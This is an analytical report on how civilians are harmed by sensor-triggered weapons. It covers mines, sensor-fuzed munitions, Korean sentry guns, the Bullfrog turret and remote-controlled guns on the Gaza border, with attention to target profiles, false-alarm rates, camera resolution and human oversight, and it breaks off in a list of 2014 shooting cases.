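# Civilians hit by sentry guns, sensor-fuzed munitions and anti-vehicle mines, and how much sensor quality matters

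## How a weapon triggered by sensors selects its target

A self-triggered weapon strikes when its sensors register a match with a stored pattern. A person places or launches it but does not choose the particular vehicle or person it hits. Mines are the most familiar example. An anti-vehicle mine, also called an anti-tank mine, lies in or beside a road until a vehicle sets it off. A sensor-fuzed munition is a shell or bomb that releases several smaller explosive charges, called submunitions, which search the ground below with sensors and fire at what matches a vehicle. A sentry gun stands on a fixed mount, detects and tracks targets by sensor, and fires either by itself or on a person's command. It is self-triggered only when it fires by itself.

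With all three weapons, a person decides in advance what sort of thing the weapon should hit, where it will operate and for how long, and the weapon fires when its sensor detects something that fits. *Target profiles* (2020), by Richard Moyes of the British non-profit Article 36, uses this to separate two broad classes of weapon. A gunner firing an ordinary shell applies force to a "where and when". She picks a place and time because she believes the target will be there. Someone laying a mine applies force to a "what", and the place and time depend on what comes along. The gunner can also be wrong if her intelligence is bad, but she has to be right about only one place at one time, while the mine-layer has to be right about everything that might pass for as long as the mine works.

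Armed forces have used such weapons for decades, mostly against objects that civilians don't own. According to the legal scholar Aurel Sari's *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun in service since 1980, finds, tracks and shoots at airborne threats with no operator input during the engagement. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that most of these systems operate where civilians are absent or barriers keep them out. It describes mines as an exception, because armies have used them much less restrictively, with what it calls unacceptable humanitarian consequences.

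### Sensing, matching and firing

Moyes breaks the process into three steps. A sensor takes a reading of its surroundings, such as a weight, a temperature or an image. The weapon compares that reading with its target profile, the set of sensor readings it treats as a target. If they match, it fires. In a pressure mine, all this happens mechanically and in an instant, and the charge explodes only if the load pressing on the mine is heavy enough.

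The sensor can detect only an object's signature, meaning whatever the object gives off or reflects that the sensor can measure. For a pressure mine, that is only weight. Article 36 uses the example of an anti-personnel mine with the profile "heavier than 10 kilograms" and an anti-vehicle mine with the profile "heavier than 150 kilograms". The designers had soldiers and tanks in mind, but most children are heavy enough to match the first profile, and a school bus matches the second as surely as an armoured carrier does.

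A target profile covers the things its designer meant to hit, plus anything else that gives the same sensor reading. A profile built on the sound of one particular warship matches very little else, but one built on the heat of vehicle engines matches every lorry and taxi in the area. Narrowing the profile makes the weapon miss intended targets whose readings fall slightly outside it. A broader profile misses fewer targets but matches more of everything else, and the user has to compensate by controlling where and when the weapon is live.

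People who work with cameras and radars distinguish between detecting, recognising and identifying an object. Detecting it means registering that something is there, recognising it means telling what class it belongs to, and identifying it means telling which type or individual it is. A guard with a thermal camera detects a warm spot, recognises a person rather than a deer once the outline is clear, and may be able to identify an enemy soldier from uniform or equipment. Which level a camera allows depends partly on distance and image resolution. Many self-triggered weapons cannot identify a target. A pressure mine only detects a load, and a weapon that senses hot engines can recognise a vehicle but cannot tell which type it is.

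### Why "civilian" has no signature

International humanitarian law, the body of rules for conduct in war, requires the warring parties to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives. They may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Whether someone is a civilian under this rule is a legal question that depends on the person's role and conduct, so even perfect identification by weight, temperature or shape would not establish it.

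Civilians are protected from attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He remains protected if he steals for personal gain, but becomes a lawful target during the theft if he is supplying the other side. A camera at the gate would record the same thing in both cases. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) retells an episode from *Army of None*, by the former US soldier Paul Scharre, in which a little girl herding goats in Afghanistan circled his sniper team and radioed its position to the Taliban. The team did not shoot her, but Devitt argues that a weapon programmed to kill might lawfully have done so. The radio call put her protection in doubt, although nothing about her looked like a fighter.

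Devitt also asks what it takes to know that somebody is a civilian, rather than guess correctly. A soldier who sees medics from Médecins Sans Frontières helping a man, and concludes that he is a civilian, may be right, but only by luck, because the organisation also treats fighters. A target profile built on a visible cue like that would have the same weakness every time it was used. Soldiers can also gain protection within seconds, by being wounded or surrendering. The ICRC notes that a man laying down his rifle and a man about to shoulder it may look similar to a sensor that registers only their movements.

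Objects are a little easier to classify than people. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying or capturing it offers a definite military advantage at the time. A tank qualifies by nature and its status rarely changes, whereas a hotel qualifies by use while troops sleep in it. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a civilian bus that carried soldiers for a time before returning to purely civilian use. A strike after that change would hit a civilian object, even though nothing a sensor could measure on the bus might have changed. In case of doubt, Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires that a person be presumed civilian and that an object normally used for civilian purposes be presumed still in civilian use.

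The ICRC therefore wants new law to ban autonomous weapons that people set off or whose target profile represents people, and to restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature. Moyes (2019) likewise supports banning systems that use sensors to pick out people as targets. The proposed ban would cover a sentry gun that fires at people by itself. A weapon whose target profile describes vehicles would fall under the restriction instead, but it is hard to see how a mine that responds only to weight could comply where buses and tanks share a road.

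Some have suggested storing profiles of protected things, such as ambulances, so that a weapon does not fire when its sensors register one. Article 36 objects that this reverses the presumption of civilian status, because it protects only what a sensor can recognise and leaves everyone else to prove to a machine that they are civilians. The objection seems right if the list replaces a commander's judgement, but the list might still prevent some attacks on ambulances if it is an extra check on a weapon that already has a narrow target profile.

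Lawyers also disagree about when the user must distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones. Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. The ICRC places the legal assessment at the moment of activation, when the user must be satisfied that every strike the weapon might make will be lawful, whoever or whatever triggers it. Sari argues that this assessment cannot discharge the duty in full. He divides verification into gathering information, judging its reliability, classifying the target in law and identifying the actual object. He reasons that because the duty concerns the object the weapon hits, it remains open until the weapon has found that object. If a gun has a supervisor, that person can still complete the verification, but a mine has only its fuze.

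### Four routes to civilian harm

The same burnt-out minibus can be the result of quite different failures, and a better sensor would help with some of them far more than with others. Civilians come to harm by four routes:

1. Sensor error. The sensor, or the classifier (the software that sorts readings into categories), gets it wrong. It registers a rifle where there is a garden tool.
2. A profile that fits civilians. The weapon works exactly as designed, and a civilian person or vehicle matches the target profile.
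3. Bystander harm. The weapon strikes a real military target, and civilians are beside it or inside it.
4. Malfunction or leftover danger. The weapon fires without a match, goes off in the wrong place, or stays live after the fighting has moved on.

Misidentification means treating a civilian person or object as a military target, and it happens on the first two routes. A machine or a person can make the mistake, or both can, as when an operator accepts a wrong label on a screen. Harm to bystanders doesn't require misidentification, and neither does a death caused by a submunition that fails to explode when it is fired and kills somebody a year later.

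The law treats the routes differently too. A civilian death beside a tank is not automatically unlawful, because the proportionality rule forbids only attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. An overbroad profile is harder to excuse. In the ICRC's view, activating a weapon against troop carriers is an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to set it off, however well the sensor performs. Existing rules already address some of the leftover danger by requiring some sensor-fuzed submunitions to have a limited active life, as Article 36 mentions.

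One incident can have more than one cause. If a family car sets off a mine ten years after a war, the mine's target profile includes civilian vehicles and the mine has also stayed live too long. Fixing either fault would have prevented the explosion.

### Three degrees of human involvement

A distant operator aims a remote-controlled gun through cameras and fires it, so the sensors help the operator aim but don't trigger the attack. With some guided weapons, too, an operator picks the target and the weapon flies to it. The US military calls a weapon "semi-autonomous" if it is intended to engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

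Weapons with an intermediate level of human control fire when they find a match unless the operator stops them. Ship-defence guns such as Phalanx can work this way, and the ICRC reports that almost all autonomous weapons now in use have a human supervisor who can intervene in real time. Mines and sensor-fuzed munitions are under the least human control. A person lays or launches them, and after that no one looks at the target before the weapon strikes it.

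Having a person fire the weapon is the safest of these arrangements only if that person has human oversight, meaning a real ability to understand, approve or stop an attack rather than mere presence. A supervisor who has a few seconds and sees one symbol on a screen may be formally able to veto an attack but lack the information to decide whether to do so. People also tend to trust a machine's output more than it deserves, which is known as automation bias.

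Oversight can fail long before an attack if the commander is badly misinformed about what a weapon will target. Article 36 gives the hypothetical example of a weapon that homes in on the heat of vehicle engines. Its makers have tested it only on armoured vehicles, and they tell the commander that it targets armoured vehicles. The tests were accurate, but nobody checked what else would trigger the weapon. A person who only launches a weapon depends entirely on such advance knowledge because they have no later chance to correct it.

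### What a small false alarm rate does in a crowd

The false alarm rate is the share of non-targets that the weapon or its operator treats as targets. Whether a rate of 2% is low depends on how many civilians there are for each fighter.

Suppose that a system observes 10,000 people, of whom 50 are fighters and 9,950 are civilians. It fires on 95% of the fighters and on 2% of the civilians. It therefore hits about 47 fighters (47.5, to be exact) and 199 civilians, so about 81% of the people it hits are civilians. In general:

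share of civilians among those hit = f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + hp]

Here p is the proportion of people observed who are fighters (0.005 in the example), h is the proportion of fighters that the system fires on (0.95), and f is the false alarm rate (0.02). Only f changes between the rows below.

| False alarm rate (invented) | Fighters hit | Civilians hit | Civilians' share of those hit |
|---|---|---|---|
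| 2% | 47.5 | 199 | about 81% |
| 1% | 47.5 | 99.5 | about 68% |
| 0.025% | 47.5 | about 2.5 | about 5% |

Halving the errors reduces the civilian share of those hit only slightly. To bring that share down to 5%, the false alarm rate has to fall about eighty-fold, to one civilian in 4,000. Detecting fighters more reliably makes almost no difference, because civilians would still make up about 80% of those hit even if the system fired on all 50 fighters.

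Changing where the system is used affects the proportion of civilians among those hit far more. If the same system, with its 2% false alarm rate, is used where half the people are fighters, civilians make up about 2% of those hit. A false alarm rate measured on a test range is therefore a poor predictor of that proportion in a market town, even if the sensor performs equally well in both places, which it may not.

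The formula also covers weapons that cannot distinguish between the two groups. If a mine goes off under any heavy vehicle, military or civilian, then f and h are equal and cancel out, so the civilian share of the vehicles hit equals the civilian share of the heavy traffic. Article 36 likewise says that, for a weapon that strikes once, the chance of hitting something military depends directly on how many civilian vehicles are around.

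The risk grows with repeated exposure. If the 2% system's errors were independent from one pass to the next, a farmer who walked by once a day would have a 45% chance of being fired on within 30 days. Real errors are seldom independent. A man whose tool resembles a rifle may well set the system off on the first morning, while his neighbour passes safely for years.

### Whether mines count as autonomous weapons

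Scholars and governments have argued for more than a decade over what an autonomous weapon is, and the broadest definitions include mines. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) divides the proposed definitions into a "standard" and a "demanding" view. Its model for the standard view is the US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". That wording alone would include landmines, missile interceptors and missiles that home in on radars. The ICRC uses nearly the same test and says explicitly that mines and sensor-fuzed munitions meet it, with or without artificial intelligence. The US wording may change, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, according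 to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

Stricter definitions require something closer to agency. The British defence ministry once reserved "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", a standard no mine could meet, but it has since softened the wording. The philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed in 2022 that an autonomous weapon must at least be able to change its own internal states in pursuit of a goal. Lundgren and Wood object that definitions like these decide the argument in advance. The British definition allowed the ministry to say that it had no such weapons, and a weapon that rewrote its own rules in the field would be nearly impossible to test as the law requires. Lundgren and Wood also find the standard view too broad for most purposes, and propose keeping it as a base and adding whatever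 criteria matter to the question at hand, such as whether the weapon targets people or objects.

The United Nations expert group on these weapons has stayed near the standard view. The December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) covered systems that identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention, and specified that a system still counts if a person set its target parameters. That matters for mines, because a person always sets their parameters. The draft also left room to exclude certain types of system later. The wording that the group agreed in 2026, as Lundgren and Wood quote it, adds that the engagement happens "in a way that results in loss of life". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* records that many delegations had thought the word "lethal" unnecessary, because lethality is an effect of using a weapon and not a characteristic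 of it. An anti-vehicle mine illustrates the difficulty, since its target profile describes a vehicle but it kills the people inside.

The dispute over terms reflects a disagreement about predictability. Some states want to distinguish "automatic" weapons from "autonomous" ones because automatic weapons respond in a fixed way, which these states consider more predictable. Article 36 accepts that predictability matters but rejects this dividing line, because both kinds of weapon sense, match and fire without a person assessing the reading. For civilians, Article 36's position fits the facts better. A pressure mine is about as predictable as a weapon can be, since it goes off under a heavy enough load, but its user cannot predict who will be driving the vehicle that triggers it.

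## Sentry guns on the Korean border and what their cameras can tell

South Korean companies have built two sentry guns that detect people, the SGR-A1 and the Super aEgis II. They designed them for the Demilitarized Zone (DMZ), a buffer strip about 250 kilometres long between North and South Korea. Very few civilians enter the DMZ, so a gun that cannot tell a civilian from a soldier is less likely to hit a civilian there than almost anywhere else.

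Samsung Techwin, then a defence subsidiary of Samsung, led the development of the SGR-A1 sentry gun, which the South Korean industry ministry announced in September 2006. According to the news agency UPI (2006), the ministry said the gun could observe up to 2.4 miles (3.9 kilometres) by day and half that by night, and expected the army to deploy hundreds from late 2007. One official hoped the robot would make up for a shrinking pool of soldiers. *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015) lists three low-light cameras, heat and motion detectors, and a light machine gun that reaches 800 metres. *A Robotic Sentry For Korea's Demilitarized Zone* (Kumagai, 2007) describes software that compares shapes with stored patterns to distinguish humans from animals and other objects.

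Sources disagree about where the gun has stood. *Infantry* (2008), from the military news site StrategyPage, reports that South Korea halted its plans for sensors and armed robots after a year-long test, because the sensors failed to detect refugees or North Korean troops crossing the zone. Missing a refugee does the refugee no harm, but this is about the only public indication of how well such sensors worked on real people, and it is unfavorable. Army Technology, citing the Korean agency Yonhap, describes a trial at a guard post "on the southern side" of the zone, which could mean inside it or just south of it. Velez-Green dates the first test in the DMZ to 2010 and mentions reports of several working units. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, notes that the 1953 armistice bars such weapons from the zone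 and concludes, contrary to Velez-Green, that neither gun ever stood there. It adds that the army tried the SGR-A1 in Afghanistan and Iraq and had retired it by 2017.

The Super aEgis II has had more commercial success. The South Korean firm DODAAM completed it in 2010. It has a colour camera, a thermal camera, a laser rangefinder and a 12.7 mm machine gun. DODAAM claims it can detect a human-sized target at 3 kilometres by day and 2.2 kilometres at night. SIPRI reports exports to Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, where the guns protect air bases and other important sites.

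Both guns use a password, but for different purposes. According to *SGR-1 sentry robot*, an entry in Military Periscope's weapons database, the SGR-A1 treats anyone entering the DMZ as an enemy and then uses voice recognition to check for an access code. This protects South Korean patrols, who can know the code, but not refugees. The Super aEgis II's operator enters a password to unlock the gun before firing, which gives some protection to everyone in front of it, provided that the operator looks properly first.

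### Whether the SGR-A1 can fire by itself

Samsung Techwin has said repeatedly that a person fires the SGR-A1. Velez-Green cites a 2007 *Popular Science* article in which the company insisted that someone must engage a key before pressing the fire button. In 2010 a company spokesman, Huh Kwang-hak, said that the robots "cannot automatically fire at detected foreign objects or figures". TribLive's *Militaries' growing use of ground robots raises ethics concerns* reports that the company also said a human in a remote bunker makes the decision, but that experts thought an operator could hack the robot to remove that step.

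Velez-Green, then a researcher at a Washington think tank, believes that the gun probably has an automatic mode. He thinks it can fire unless a human stops it (a human "on the loop"), as well as wait for a human's command (a human "in the loop"). He relies partly on a 2007 remark by Myung Ho Yoo, who led the Samsung team, that the decision to shoot "should be made by a human, not the robot". Velez-Green takes "should" to imply that the robot could make it. He also cites a California Polytechnic State University report for the US Office of Naval Research, the roboticist Ronald Arkin and several news outlets. He adds that Samsung and South Korea could hardly admit to an automatic mode after the bad press the idea had brought them. He concedes that the conflicting reports leave the matter unsettled.

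Yoo's remark is weak evidence of an automatic mode, since an engineer could say the same about a gun without one. The number of news outlets adds little unless they had separate evidence. Samsung's denial is weaker evidence if the company would deny the feature either way, but that doesn't make the feature more likely. Human Rights Watch (2012), which was campaigning against such weapons, called the gun a "precursor" to a fully autonomous weapon in a photo caption and said that the gun fires if a human grants the command. So at least one prominent critic accepted the maker's account of how the gun worked. SIPRI likewise reports that the gun only alerts an operator, who then takes control, speaks to the person through the gun's loudspeaker and decides whether to shoot. Each gun reportedly needs a crew of at least two, an operator and a commander.

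There is no such dispute about the Super aEgis II. DODAAM originally designed it to carry out every step alone, including giving a spoken warning. SIPRI reports that prospective buyers worried it would make mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the company added modes in which a person approves or supervises each attack. The gun still has its fully automatic mode, and Army Guide's *Super aEgis II Robot* lists both manual and autonomous firing. DODAAM says that all its customers have chosen the mode in which a person must give the command. If so, people control the gun because customers chose that mode, and a customer could reverse that choice.

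Velez-Green thinks that militaries have good reason to let the guns fire without human approval at a border like Korea's. An operator watching several guns from a distant base might lose track during a mass attack, and a sniper might escape before the operator approved a shot. He may well be right, but this weakens his other claim, that a supervisor makes the automatic mode acceptably safe, because an operator too overloaded to approve attacks in time is also too overloaded to veto them. He accepts that the supervisor would probably be too late to save the first civilians and could only stop the gun from hitting more.

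### "Any person" as a target profile

No published account records a civilian killed or injured by either gun. This is weak evidence that the guns are safe, because armies have used few of them, apparently with a person firing, and have said little about how they were used. SIPRI mentions an allegation that South Korean troops used the Athena, a vehicle-mounted version of the Super aEgis II, in combat in Iraq, but almost no details are public.

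SIPRI states that these guns cannot distinguish civilian from military targets, because they recognise people chiefly by heat and motion. Velez-Green argues that in the DMZ they don't need to, because the zone is so heavily fortified that anyone who gets within range can reasonably be presumed to be a combatant. He says Samsung's engineers programmed the gun on that basis. If only soldiers enter the zone, a gun that fires on everyone will hit only soldiers, however crude its sensors are. The fences and guards then provide the distinction the law requires, by keeping civilians out.

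Lawyers disagree about whether the automatic mode is lawful. According to SIPRI, some consider it necessarily unlawful because the gun can neither distinguish civilians from combatants nor judge proportionality. Others accept it where it is reasonable to assume that no civilians are present and where the circumstances would make force proportionate, and they give the DMZ as an example.

The second view assumes that the zone will stay empty, but it is not quite empty now. The farming village of Daeseong-dong is in its southern half. Velez-Green says that most North Korean refugees travel through China, Laos and Thailand, so a few may still walk south. Suppose that 18 infiltrators and 2 refugees cross one stretch of the border in a year. If a gun fires on everyone, a tenth of the people it hits are refugees. If a famine then sends 200 refugees across the same stretch and the number of infiltrators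 stays the same, refugees make up about 92% of the people it hits. The gun and its cameras are the same in both years, and the commander may not learn that the assumption has failed until after the dead are counted.

Defecting soldiers are harder to deal with than refugees. A deserter may arrive in enemy uniform with his rifle on his back, and he remains a lawful target until he shows that he is surrendering. His safety then depends on whether a person or a machine detects the surrender.

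### What a camera can show at two kilometres

Whether a person or software makes the decision, it rests largely on an image, and the detail in that image depends on how many pixels the target covers. Engineers express a camera's sharpness as the angle that one pixel covers, often in milliradians. One milliradian spans one metre at a distance of one kilometre. The number of pixels across a target is

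pixels = width of target / (distance × angle per pixel in radians)

A camera with a resolution of 0.1 milliradian per pixel would show a person half a metre wide as 2.5 pixels across at 2 kilometres (0.5 / (2,000 × 0.0001)). The camera is hypothetical, but two of the distances below come from real guns. The Super aEgis II has a claimed daytime detection range of 3 kilometres, and the SGR-A1's machine gun has a range of 800 metres.

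| Distance | Width covered by one pixel | Pixels across the person |
|---|---|---|
| 3 km | 30 cm | 1.7 |
| 2 km | 20 cm | 2.5 |
| 800 m | 8 cm | about 6 |
| 400 m | 4 cm | about 12 |

Such numbers are usually judged against the Johnson criteria, named after John Johnson, a US Army scientist who tested in 1958 how much detail observers needed to make out a target. He measured detail in line pairs, each one dark and one light stripe, across the target's narrower dimension. For an even chance of success, his observers needed about one line pair to detect an object, four to recognise its class and a little over six to identify its type. A line pair takes at least two pixels, so the thresholds come to roughly 2, 8 and 13 pixels.

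By that standard, the invented camera can detect a person at 2 kilometres but cannot reliably show that the object is a person. At 800 metres, which is within the machine gun's range, the image is still slightly short of the threshold for recognition. At 400 metres the person is clearly human, and the image is close to the threshold for identification. But Johnson worked mostly with vehicles, and identifying a tank's type is easier than seeing what a man has in his hands. A rifle and a hoe handle are each only a few centimetres thick, so at 400 metres each is about one pixel wide. Software that combines many frames may do somewhat better than Johnson's observers, but it cannot recover detail that no frame contains.

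A zoom lens helps a great deal. Army Guide lists a 30-times zoom on the Super aEgis II's colour camera, and zooming in by a factor of five would give the invented camera the same detail at 2 kilometres as it had at 400 metres. If the image is 1,000 pixels wide, this narrows the view at 2 kilometres from 200 metres of ground to 40. A gun can search with the wide view and then zoom in on whatever it finds, so in clear daylight a good camera might well show a rifle at that distance. Better equipment could therefore prevent some mistakes.

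At night the gun depends more on its thermal camera, which registers heat radiation instead of reflected light. The camera doesn't show colours or most markings, because a badge or a red cross is usually about as warm as the cloth around it. A soldier's jacket and a farmer's may look the same. The claimed range of the SGR-A1 halves after dark. The range falls more sharply for another South Korean border robot, which runs along a rail and, according to its published description, carries a camera but no gun. Janes, a defence publisher, reports that its range for tracking moving objects 30 centimetres square is more than a kilometre by day and 200 metres or more at night.

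These figures also assume a clear view. Fog scatters light, and thick fog dims heat images too. Leaves hide part of a body, and a man crouching in long grass may show only his head and shoulders, so the camera captures far fewer pixels of him. Someone bent under a load of firewood has an outline that may not match anything in the software's training data.

The makers have added or promised features beyond detecting a human shape. SIPRI cites one report that the Super aEgis II can sense explosives under a person's outer clothing, and another that DODAAM was working on software to tell friend from foe by features of the uniform. Neither feature would identify a civilian. If the explosives detection relies on the thermal camera, a bag of rice under a coat might look much like a bomb. Uniform recognition could save some of the user's own soldiers, but it wouldn't help a refugee, who has no uniform,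 and it could mark a deserter as an enemy because he is still wearing the enemy's uniform.

### Recognising surrender

The SGR-A1 can reportedly recognise surrender. SIPRI describes the signal as raised arms, and Velez-Green also mentions dropping a weapon. Human Rights Watch published a 2007 photograph of a test in which a soldier played a surrendering enemy, but no results from such tests are public.

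Raised arms change a person's whole outline, so a camera should be able to pick them out at distances where it cannot show a rifle. But not everyone who surrenders raises their arms. A wounded man may be unable to, and a woman carrying a child will not put the child down. Some people lie flat when they hear a loudspeaker warning in the dark, and some run. Others may not hear the warning over wind or gunfire.

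A sentry gun that fires unless people raise their arms makes civilians prove that they are harmless. Article 36 objected to lists of protected objects for the same reason.

Even a perfect image can't show whether a man walking south with a rifle is an infiltrator or a deserter who intends to hand it over at the first guard post. A human sentry on the spot can't tell either, but can call out, wait, take cover and see what the man does next. An operator using the SGR-A1's loudspeaker can do some of that too, and has less reason to hurry because nobody is shooting at the operator. Ordering operators to wait and talk would probably help deserters more than a sharper camera would.

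### The Bullfrog and the newer gun turrets

The best-known gun turret of 2025 and 2026 is the Bullfrog, from the American start-up Allen Control Systems. It carries a standard machine gun and aims at drones using cameras and software trained on labelled images. The US Marine Corps chose it in July 2026 for a vehicle-mounted air defence system, and the Army and Navy already use it (Sampson, 2026, *US Marine Corps turns to AI-powered Bullfrog as drone threats expand*). The company has also signed a contract with the armed forces of South Korea and the United Arab Emirates (Sengupta, *Allen Control Systems to supply Bullfrog weapon systems to South Korea, UAE*).

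A target profile that describes drones is far less dangerous to civilians than one that describes people, although bullets that miss a drone could still hit someone when they fall. But the Bullfrog turret may not be limited to drones. TechSpot's *The Marines' new AI gun can track and target people* (2026) points to company footage in which the turret switches from objects in the air to targets on the ground, and finds no visible software protection against selecting people. Despite its headline, the article says only that the turret "appears capable" of this, and the promotional footage doesn't show how the Marines will configure theirs.

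Allen Control Systems has described human approval differently to different audiences. In March 2025 it expected a United Nations resolution on autonomous weapons to leave it unaffected, because it automated only the aiming and humans kept full control, according to Mathews (2025) in *Gun turret startup Allen Control Systems raises $30 million Series A round*. But its chief strategy officer, Brice Cooper, had told *Wired* that the system was "fully autonomous-capable" and that the company was waiting for the government to determine its needs, as Tangermann reports in *US Military Tests AI-Powered Machine Gun*. Trade press accounts also differ. Sengupta puts the human "on the loop", whereas Army Recognition's *U.S.'s Bullfrog Counter-UAS System Wins South Korea, UAE Orders* describes a human "in the loop" who gives the command to fire.

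All these statements can be true if the turret has both modes and its current users require approval for each shot. People disputed whether the SGR-A1 had an automatic mode, but Allen Control Systems advertises one, so protecting people depends on a setting and the policy behind it.

TechSpot doubts that an operator's approval is worth much when software has already found, tracked and recommended the target. That seems right for a fast drone, which may leave the operator only a second or two. Someone walking towards a base from 800 metres away gives the operator minutes, enough time to notice much that the software could have missed. Whether the operator notices depends on how many screens they have to watch, what their orders are and how good the picture is.

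Published test results reveal little about the risk to civilians. Army Recognition's *US Turns to AI-Powered Bullfrog Turret to Address Growing Threat* gives the only accuracy figure in circulation, a false negative rate below 2%, which means that the software misses fewer than two drones in a hundred. The risk to civilians depends instead on the false alarm rate, and software that missed no drones could still label every bird and kite a drone. There is no published figure for how often the Bullfrog mistakes something else for a drone, how well it recognises people, or whether it can tell an armed person from an unarmed one. Accounts of its demonstrations describe only drones as targets. The Reuters journalist Jeans describes one in Texas where it brought a drone down in flames and later jammed.

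Jeans also reports that the Bullfrog, which costs about $350,000, could serve as a stationary sentry on perimeters such as the US-Mexico border. He doesn't say whether it would guard against drones or people there. Velez-Green, who defended an automatic SGR-A1 in Korea, wrote that such a gun would "surely do more harm than good" on the US-Mexico border, because the vast majority of people who cross it illegally are no military threat.

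## Remote-controlled machine guns around Gaza

Since 2008 Israeli soldiers have been able to fire machine guns on the Gaza border from control rooms several kilometres away. The guns do not fire on their own. The land in front of them is very different from the Korean DMZ. Palestinians farm it, collect rubble on it and live beside it, and armed groups use it to plant bombs and fire rockets, so the operator has to tell civilians from fighters on a screen.

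### From Sentry Tech to "Spot and Strike"

The Israeli arms maker Rafael sells the system as Sentry Tech. The Israeli army calls it Roeh Yoreh, which English-language reports translate as See-Shoot or Spot and Strike. Each unit is an unmanned tower with a camera and a machine gun under an armoured cover. The idea goes back to Israel's withdrawal from Gaza in 2005. Defense Industry Daily's *Israel Deploying "See-Shoot" RWS Along Gaza* quotes Gabi Ashkenazi, then the outgoing deputy chief of the general staff, as saying the army would have less ground in which to stop attackers and would use instant pictures to gain time instead.

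Some reports at the time hinted at automatic firing. Defense Industry Daily wrote that a human still had to activate and fire the gun "for now". A *Wired* article reposted on Norman Finkelstein's website described a plan for "automated kill zones" with a no-go area almost 1,500 metres deep. In the system the army deployed, a human operator still fired the gun.

The first unit went up north of Gaza in early 2008. In Ynet's *IDF deploys new anti-terror system around Gaza* (2008), a military official promised that soldiers would "be able to distinguish between terrorists and innocent civilians". A year earlier, a senior Israeli official had described the job differently, saying "Nobody has any business approaching our border fence." Soldiers need a camera good enough to show who somebody is if they have to tell terrorists from civilians, but they need to know only where somebody is if the job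 is to keep everyone away from the fence.

Sources disagree about the guns' range. StrategyPage's *FemBots Roam The Desert* (2010) gives 2,000 metres for the heavier 12.7 mm guns and 800 metres for the 7.62 mm guns on some towers, while Aviation Week's *Israel Defends Gaza Border With Remote-Control Guns* mentions only the lighter type. *Between the Fence and a Hard Place* (2010), by the United Nations humanitarian office (OCHA) and the World Food Programme (WFP), gives a range of up to 1,500 metres. At the longer distances, a camera without a strong zoom barely shows that a target is human, as with the Korean guns.

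### From the alert to the shot

The fullest account of how soldiers use the guns is Haaretz's *Lethal joysticks* (2010), which draws on interviews with operators and officers. Together with details from OCHA and WFP, it gives this sequence:

1. A camera, ground sensor, aircraft or drone picks up someone near the fence. A lookout, typically a woman of 18 to 20, follows the person on her monitors.
2. She judges from the person's gait, and from what they are carrying, whether they are a civilian or a threat. The army calls this "incriminating".
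3. Her shift commander comes to look at the screen. If the shift commander agrees, she passes the case to the battalion's operations room.
4. The battalion commander or his deputy decides whether to open fire. He can also have the tower's cover opened as a threat, or order a shot near the person.
5. A lookout with extra training takes the seat at the gun's controls. An officer in the next room controls one of two safety catches. She aims with a joystick, presses a button and hears the shots through a microphone.

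All this takes less than two minutes. Someone walking at a normal pace covers about 170 metres in two minutes, so a person first noticed 300 metres from the fence could be more than halfway there before the commander decides.

A camera beside the gun sends what Haaretz calls a clear image of the target, but its earlier article *IDF's newest heroes* (2010) describes black-and-white screens that become useless in fog, when the lookouts switch to radar. Radar can show that something is moving, but not whether a man has a rifle. According to StrategyPage, the soldiers work four-hour shifts because watching a screen tires them.

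On paper this is much more human oversight than most weapons get. A lookout knows her stretch of land and many of the people who visit it, and she is in no danger herself. But the people in the chain don't provide fully separate checks, because they rely on the same picture and on her description of it. Suppose a lookout wrongly incriminates one civilian in 20, and each of two commanders would make the same mistake equally often. All three would be wrong about only one civilian in 8,000 if they judged independently, but about one in 20 if the commanders accepted her word.

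The interviews suggest the real figure could be nearer the second case. Major Uri Avital, an officer in the Field Intelligence Corps, calls the lookout "the professional, the authority" on identification, and says the battalion commander "often" comes to look at the screen, which implies that sometimes he doesn't. Bar Keren, a 20-year-old operator, says she only makes recommendations and the commander decides. Each of them can reasonably regard the other as the main safeguard.

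### Shootings near the fence

The army has publicly credited the system with a shooting in December 2009. According to a *Jerusalem Post* report quoted by the Palestinian media centre JMCC, operators fired on four "terrorists" on their way to cross the border, killing two and wounding a third, before soldiers called in an attack helicopter. The army later released footage, which *IDF Unveils Gaza Border Defense System* (Greenberg, 2010) said showed the system targeting one of the attackers. The National's *Israel paves the way for killing by remote control* places the dead several hundred metres inside the fence. These accounts seem to rely on the army's description of who the four were.

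The army has refused to say how many people the guns have killed. Haaretz put the number at several dozen by mid-2010 and described the dead as terrorists, without saying how anyone had checked.

OCHA and WFP report that the Israeli army killed 22 civilians, six of them children, and injured 146 in the restricted areas near the fence between the end of Israel's winter offensive in January 2009 and July 2010. Over roughly the same period, 41 militants died in or near these areas, so about a third of the Palestinians killed there were civilians. The two agencies say that soldiers often used the remote-controlled guns to shoot at people entering the areas, but tanks and aircraft fired there too. The agencies did not count casualties by weapon, so it is unknown how many of the 22 civilians the remote-controlled guns killed.

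Human Rights Watch investigated seven shootings near the fence in early 2014. Four people died:

- Amina Qdeih, about 58, who had an intellectual disability, got lost after a wedding and walked towards the fence at night. The army said its forces had ordered a suspect to stop, fired warning shots and then aimed at the legs. A bullet hit her in the abdomen. Her family said that she had difficulty speaking, and she may not have understood the order.
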